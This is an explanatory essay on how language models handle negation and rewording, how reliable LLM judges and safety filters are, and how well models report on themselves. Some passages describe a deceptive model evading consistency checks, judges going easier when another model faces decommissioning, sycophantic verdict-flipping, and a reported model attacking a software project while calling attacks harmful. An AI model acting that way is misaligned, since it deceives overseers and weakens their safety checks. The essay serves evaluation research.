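Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Liu and colleagues started with people's judgements of which of two summaries was better and reversed 10% of them to imitate mistakes. They scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranked the summaries by this score. They used the ranking to produce a new set of comparisons without contradictions, and created a second set by asking for the worse summary instead of the better one.

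Only the second set made Llama 3 8B more consistent under negation. The gain was large, and scores on each of the other measures fell by less than one point. But the model did not get better at choosing summaries, as its agreement with human judgements was 70.1% without the negated comparisons and 69.7% with them.

### Warnings, personas and calibration

Changing the prompt takes less compute than training. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried prompts that warn a model about negation and prompts that give it a persona. These raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17% over the strongest alternatives, and accuracy on one class of negated sentences by up to 25.14%. The results were unstable when they reordered a prompt without changing its meaning, so a developer who edits a working prompt could lose the benefit. Within a family of models, accuracy depended more on how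 much a model attended to negative words than on its size.

Truong and colleagues told models that a question required reasoning about negation. This raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on four inference tests and lowered it by 7 on a fifth. It did not help the smaller GPT-Neo models.

Calibration corrects a model's preferences after it has answered. When Liu and colleagues used models to rank summaries, they asked for each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which cancels a preference for whichever summary comes first. The correlation with human rankings rose by 0.01 to 0.04, but the method requires asking every question twice.

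A developer could correct a preference for "yes" in the same way, by measuring it on a balanced set of questions and subtracting it from the model's score for "yes". But a correction measured with one wording may be wrong for another, since changing the wording shifted Gemma 4 12B's lean from "no" to "yes".

### What a better grasp of "not" leaves unchanged

A simple model shows why one repair may not be enough. Suppose that a model's tendency to answer "yes", measured in log-odds, is

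b + su + kt

Here b is the model's response bias, s is the strength of its sycophancy, and k is the strength of its knowledge. The variable u is +1 if the user seems to believe the sentence, −1 if the user seems to disbelieve it, and 0 if the user expresses no view. The variable t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. If the model ignores "not", it uses the value of t for the sentence without the negation. It answers "yes" when the total is positive.

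The totals below are for b = 3, s = 3 and k = 2. The user expresses a view only in the last row, where each sentence comes from a user who believes it.

| Repair | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | yes, yes |
| Comprehension only | 5 | 1 | yes, yes |
| Calibration only | 2 | 2 | yes, yes |
| Both | 2 | −2 | yes, no |
| Both, with a convinced user | 5 | 1 | yes, yes |

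In the second row, the comprehension repair works, since "not" now lowers the total by four, but the bias still produces a "yes". Calibration alone fails because it can't make "not" affect the total. Both repairs together fail once users express a belief, because neither changes s.

Real models are more complicated, but the evidence gives reasons to expect something similar in them. Some models agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which can't be explained by misreading "not" because neither statement contains the word. Post-training may also fix one cause of inconsistency while creating another. It improved InstructGPT's reasoning about negation, but chatbot training seems to have made Llama 3.1 tend to answer "no" in moral dilemmas.

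Most of these repairs were tested only on the task they were meant to improve. Hasan and colleagues' benchmark would allow a broader check because it includes questions without negation, some with "yes" as the right answer and some with "no". If a repair raised accuracy on the negated questions but the model still said "yes" to nearly all the questions without negation, the repair would have improved comprehension without removing the bias toward "yes".

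## Trusting a model's answers on questions of safety

Suppose a company has a language model check 100 plans before other AI systems carry them out, and 20 of the plans are unsafe. If the model answers "yes" to every question, it classifies 80 plans correctly when the company asks "Is it safe?" but only 20 when the company asks "Is it unsafe?"

| Question | Right answers | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans wrongly stopped |
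|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe?" | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| "Is it unsafe?" | 20 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |

The judge is useless with either wording, but a company could miss this if it looked only at accuracy, which is fairly high with the first wording, or only at how many unsafe plans the judge caught, which is very high with the second.

"Yes, this is safe" is informative only if the judge says it more often about safe plans than about unsafe ones:

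odds of safety after "yes" = odds before × P("yes" if safe) / P("yes" if unsafe)

If 80 of 100 plans are safe, the odds that a plan is safe are 80 to 20, or 4, before the judge answers. A judge that always answers "yes" leaves the odds at 4. If a judge approves 95% of the safe plans and 40% of the unsafe ones, its approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, which gives 9.5. That judge approves 76 safe plans and 8 unsafe ones, so nearly one in ten approved plans is still unsafe.

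Real safety filters can behave like the judge in the table. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven of them on replies to Chinese prompts. On three kinds of role-play prompt, one filter, PolyGuard, labelled 98.66% to 99.95% of the safe replies as unsafe. It seemed good at catching unsafe replies to these prompts because it labelled nearly every reply unsafe.

### Models that judge other models

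Developers use language models as judges to score other models on benchmarks, filter content and supply feedback during training. They usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but this comparison doesn't show whether the verdicts would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

Studies from 2025 found that language models used as judges often contradict themselves even without a negation. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), judges scored replies out of five and also compared them directly. Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. In 15.2% of the small groups of replies, its preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) or otherwise failed to form a ranking. The first figure somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because it includes cases where a judge gives two replies the same score and then prefers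 one, which can simply result from rounding.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) gave judges each pair of replies in both orders. On difficult cases, where one model wrote all the replies, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their preference nearly a quarter of the time. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks, so replacing the models with people would not have solved the problem.

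No published study appears to swap just the words "safe" and "unsafe". *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, putting opposite questions to 14 judges. In one task, the judge saw a prohibited goal, a prompt designed to get help with it, and a model's reply. It had to say whether the reply gave concrete guidance that would enable the goal or, in the opposite version, whether the reply avoided such guidance. In another, it had to say whether a text was "toxic" or, in the opposite version, whether it was "non-toxic". The judges reasoned step by step before answering.

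| Judge | Contradictory on "provided" and "avoided" | Contradictory on "toxic" and "non-toxic" | Accepted both, all tasks | Rejected both, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 2.1% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.7% | 3.2% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 7.4% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.7% | 70.9% | 11% | 18% |
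| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.0% | 44.9% | 11% | 48% |

The last two columns also cover judgements of truthfulness and grammar. They follow from two published figures, the share of contradictory pairs (d) and the share of all answers that were "yes" (y):

accepted both = (d + 2y − 1) / 2

rejected both = (d − 2y + 1) / 2

The strongest judges contradicted themselves far less often than the small ones, but more often than random variation would explain. GPT-5 mini changed its answer in 0.8% of cases when given the same prompt three times, but contradicted itself on opposite prompts in 5.7% of cases on average. A model's consistency on one task can be a poor predictor of its consistency on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar questions and 70.9% of the toxicity questions.

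GPT-5 contradicted itself five times as often on "provided" and "avoided" as on "toxic" and "non-toxic". One reason may be that "concrete guidance" is vague. In one case, someone asked for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 classified the reply as providing guidance, on the grounds that it named specific design elements, and also as avoiding guidance, on the grounds that the description was only general. Hwang and colleagues regard this as reasoning made up to fit a verdict. But the reply might instead be borderline, so that GPT-5 could reasonably classify it either way. Under either explanation, a developer using GPT-5 as a filter would get a verdict that depended on which question they asked.

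Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion instead of the question. They took medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors wrote the criteria for a good reply, and had a model reverse each criterion. The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, should have changed its verdict each time, but it did so for 16.8% of replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. It marked both the criterion and its reverse "not met" for 82.4% and 64.7% of the replies, respectively.

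Some of this double rejection may be correct. If a criterion requires a reply to recommend an ambulance and its reverse requires the reply to advise against one, a reply that never mentions ambulances meets neither. But the judge also did badly when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and replaced a reply written to meet it with one written to violate it. Its verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of cases and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Nothing was negated in this test, so trouble with negation can't be the main explanation for the judge's poor performance.

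A judge can also answer consistently while using a different definition of "safe" from the one it was given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered safety policies, including one under which any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers kept the definitions but renamed the categories "1" and "2", the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. They had evidently understood the policies, but reverted to the standard they had learned in training when the categories were called "safe" and "unsafe".

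Objections from a user change many more verdicts than rewording does. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine leading models on tasks such as detecting unsafe or toxic text. Repeating the question or making a trivial change to the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71%, and a second model that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. The new verdict was usually worse. *Jagged Judges* used items on which the models were likely to be uncertain, so these rates are probably higher than a developer would see on ordinary material. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts of the nine when the question was simply repeated, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

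### Asking a model about itself

Some behaviour is hard to test, such as what a model would do over several weeks with access to a company's systems. One alternative is to ask the model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are, using nine evaluations of behaviour that included giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They measured how often each model misbehaved in various situations and then asked it to predict those rates. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each situation was an academic subject, and the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

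They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with each model's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
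| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general, and somewhat worse than other models' answers about themselves. The leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones did. On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was hardly any self-knowledge to find. But they differed a great deal on the tests of whether they broke rules when using tools, and their self-predictions were still weak there.

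Asking models about themselves instead of a generic AI agent changed their answers only for harmful behaviour, where they predicted rates 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject. Asking the question in both forms would not expose this bias in a model's own favour, because the model can give consistent but wrong answers, such as "no" when asked whether it would give in and "yes" when asked whether it would stand firm.

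Having a second model check the self-report may not help much. Contreras, who found almost no link between 25 models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their replies, also had other models rate the replies. Self-descriptions of responsiveness, a broad measure of helpfulness, had a correlation of 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. For guardedness, the trait closest to caution, people's ratings were the most reliable of all, and their correlation with self-descriptions was −0.14.

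*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a model's report about its own state changes when only the language around it changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They also had a tool that did nothing, although its description said it would clear processing strain and return them to a neutral state.

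After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had reported little strain to begin with, and about 1.4 to 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In a comparison group, the tool only reported that the system was working. Claude's ratings did not change in that group, and GPT-5.1's fell by only 0.08. Most of the effect came from the tool's description. The effect was just as large when the tool returned a neutral message, and in two of the models it persisted after an instruction to ignore such language and report only on progress with the task.

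Nobody knows what a strain rating measures in a language model, if it measures anything. Szeider points out that the description might have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. But the models' situation had not improved, and an evaluator reading the ratings would have thought it had. No one has tested whether a model's report that it is behaving safely would shift in the same way, for instance after it reads that a safety system is active.

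What a model says about an action can also differ from what it does. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model attacked a real software project during a test, but when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

### Overseeing a model that knows more than its examiners

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr) proposes a way to find a model's mistakes when the examiner doesn't know the right answers. The examiner asks several related questions and checks the answers against a rule that any correct set of answers would obey. For instance, a chess engine should give the same evaluation to two positions that are equivalent under the rules, even if no human knows the correct evaluation.

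"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" found logical inconsistencies in every area it tested. A chess engine that plays better than any person gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. A model making bail decisions released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his criminal record.

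Negation pairs are the simplest checks of this kind, and a little arithmetic shows what they can prove. When a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of contradictories, exactly one of the answers is wrong. When its answers agree with each other, either both are right or both are wrong. If d is the share of pairs with contradictory answers, then

d/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − d/2

GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.67% of the pairs about whether a reply provided dangerous guidance. If "provided" and "avoided" are true contradictories, one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 5.3% of all its verdicts were wrong. Calculating this minimum doesn't require an answer key, but without one, the error rate could be as high as 94.7%. Even a model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0 to 100%.

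Consistency is still a useful sign of accuracy in practice. Feng and colleagues ranked 13 judges by consistency and by performance on two benchmarks with known answers. The consistency ranking correlated with the benchmark rankings at 0.80 and 0.89. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* likewise found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. A weak model makes many unrelated mistakes, and these show up as contradictions.

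This relationship could stop holding if developers trained models to pass the checks. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to reverse its answers under negation, it became much more consistent but no better at choosing summaries. A consistency check would also fail to detect a model that consistently tracks something other than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection against searching for truth inside models.

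A model that is trying to mislead its examiners is an even harder case. To call a dangerous plan safe without contradicting itself, it only has to answer "yes" to "Is it safe?" and "no" to "Is it unsafe?" It can do this even when the questions come in separate conversations, because it can work out the false answer afresh each time. An examiner can ask for more detail, such as what would happen at each step of the plan, and check the answers for contradictions. That makes lying harder, but a model that understands the plan better than the examiner may still be able to keep its answers consistent.

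Language models acting as judges give different verdicts depending on what is at stake. *Context Over Content* tested three judges on 1,520 replies, some harmless and some openly harmful, and varied only one short sentence in the instructions, which described what would happen to the model that had written the replies. The judges were more lenient when that sentence said that low scores would lead to the model's retraining or decommissioning. They may have learned this habit from human writing, since people also mark more gently when a low mark has serious consequences, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they were protecting the other model. Varying the stakes while keeping the question the same revealed the leniency. Asking whether a reply is "safe" and then whether it is "unsafe" would not reveal it in a uniformly lenient judge, because the two answers would be consistent.

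### Does the answer express a belief?

People often describe a model's answer as its belief. If a model answers both that a plan is safe and that it is unsafe, it is hard to tell which answer reflects a belief, if either does.

Herrmann and Levinstein, whose probes had labelled negated facts backwards, proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They apply to a representation inside the model, not directly to its answers:

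- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about a good deal of what the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work across topics and kinds of sentence.
- **Use.** The model's behaviour should depend on it.

Many of the results on negation show a failure to meet at least one of these standards. A probe that is right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in Spain" lacks both coherence and uniformity. In some open models, the activations separated true negations from false ones, but the answers did not. Those models had an accurate and coherent representation that they did not fully use.

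On one view, a model that accepts both a claim and its negation has no belief either way. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we find them largely consistent. When we say a guard believes a door is locked, we predict, among other things, that she will deny it is unlocked. If she agrees with both statements, we can no longer predict anything by saying she believes one of them.

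People are inconsistent too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Roughly a fifth of survey respondents accepted both a statement and its reversal in the studies that Krosnick reviewed. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once thinking that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He thought this happened because his beliefs came in separate fragments, and he used different ones on different occasions.

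This comparison helps models only up to a point. Lewis relied on each of his fragments in getting around town, and he gave up the inconsistency once he noticed it. A model with a strong lean towards "yes" may have nothing comparable behind its answer. Double agreement about one plan doesn't prove that the model has no belief about it, but if it agrees with nearly everything, its "yes" is no evidence of one. (For an evaluator this matters more than the philosophical question, because a belief is of interest here only if it helps to predict what the model will say or do next.)

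Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured something between having a belief and lacking one. Suppose that a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two look equally strong when considered alone. They define the stability of a belief P as

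γ(P) = (number of other statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of other statements x)

The statements x are all those that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability it gives to anything it believes. If a belief's probability stays above t alongside 44 of 50 such statements, its stability is 0.88. That was the typical stability for statements about the locations of cities, compared with 0.71 for statements about what medicines treat.

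They estimated these probabilities in 12 open models with probes, using sentences of the form "Given x, P" for the conditional ones. They then repeatedly challenged the models about beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the less stable beliefs changed more on average. How strongly a model supports a claim therefore doesn't fully determine how much that support will change when the model is challenged. The estimates were also close to coherent, typically needing adjustments of only 0.015 to 0.062, but this test compared beliefs with conditional statements, not with their negations. A probe's reading of "Given x, P" may also differ from what the model would conclude if it actually learned x.

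Role-play more sharply separates what a model says from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. They used truth probes to measure whether the models came to represent these claims as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested whether the models would defend the claims when challenged. The results for Llama 3.3 70B depended on how they had changed the model.

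| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the false claims | Defended the claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| On examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| On the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| On material that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The misaligned model's row is only roughly comparable because that model was not playing a historical figure and its claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, were different. Simply telling the model who to be made it identify as the character every time, again with little change in what it represented as true.

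A model that calls a plan safe while playing a reckless engineer may still represent the plan as unsafe, and a probe might reveal this. But some training changes the representation as well as the answer, and then both the probe and the answer would be wrong. How firmly a model defends an answer is also an unreliable guide to what it represents internally. A model trained on a character's values defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, even though its internal representations had changed less than half as much.

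### A testing procedure

An evaluator who wants to know what a model's "yes, this is safe" is worth can find out much of it with a fairly simple test:

1. Collect about equal numbers of safe and unsafe plans, with the verdicts already settled by people or by experiment.
2. Define "safe" so that every plan is either safe or unsafe, and write two questions, "Is this plan safe?" and "Is this plan unsafe?"
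3. Ask each question in a new conversation, and ask it twice in exactly the same words.
4. Let the model answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".
5. Work out how often it is right in each of the four combinations of plan and question, and report the lowest figure.

The repeated questions in the third step separate the effect of wording from random variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used this design with 25 judges in *JudgeSense*. They asked each question twice in each of two wordings, then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. They ignored the result if a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because changing the wording can barely lower the agreement of a judge that answers almost at random, which can make it look insensitive to wording.

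Scoring needs as much care as the questions. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a template that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" but did not adjust the scoring to match, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. A test that deliberately reverses its questions is especially prone to this mistake, so someone should check the answer key for each wording by hand.

The four combinations matter because different bad judges fail in different ones.

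| Judge | Safe plan, "safe?" | Safe plan, "unsafe?" | Unsafe plan, "safe?" | Unsafe plan, "unsafe?" | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Calls every plan unsafe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Fairly good | 95% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 85% | 70% |

The competence floor compares questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no". It would detect the first of these judges, but the one that calls every plan unsafe would score 50%. That judge is perfectly consistent, and its failure shows only in the separate figures for safe and unsafe plans. Averages can hide failures in better models too. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions in plain and negated forms and with different suggested answers, and found that a model could have strong average accuracy but almost no robustness across the whole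 set of framings.

Without an "unsure" option, a model has to pick an answer even when it has little basis for one, as GPT-5.2 did with the claims about grammar. "Unsure" should count as neither right nor wrong. A model that judges 70% of unsafe plans correctly and 5% incorrectly, and answers "unsure" on the other 25%, is safer than one that judges 75% correctly and 25% incorrectly, provided that a person reviews the "unsure" cases. Evaluators should therefore publish the shares of both right and wrong answers, because a model that always answered "unsure" would have no wrong answers.

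A company could also use the same pair of questions to filter plans once the judge is in use, letting a plan through only if the judge says that it is safe and, in another conversation, that it is not unsafe. The fairly good judge in the table wrongly approves 15% of unsafe plans when asked the first question and 30% when asked the second. If the mistakes were independent, only 4.5% of unsafe plans would pass both. If the judge made its mistakes about the same plans each time, 15% would pass, the same as with the first question alone. The company can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing the judge on plans whose safety is already known.

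Such a test needs many unsafe plans. If a judge catches all 20 unsafe plans in a sample, it could still miss up to 14% of unsafe plans in general (at 95% confidence). It would have to catch 300 out of 300 to lower that limit to 1%.
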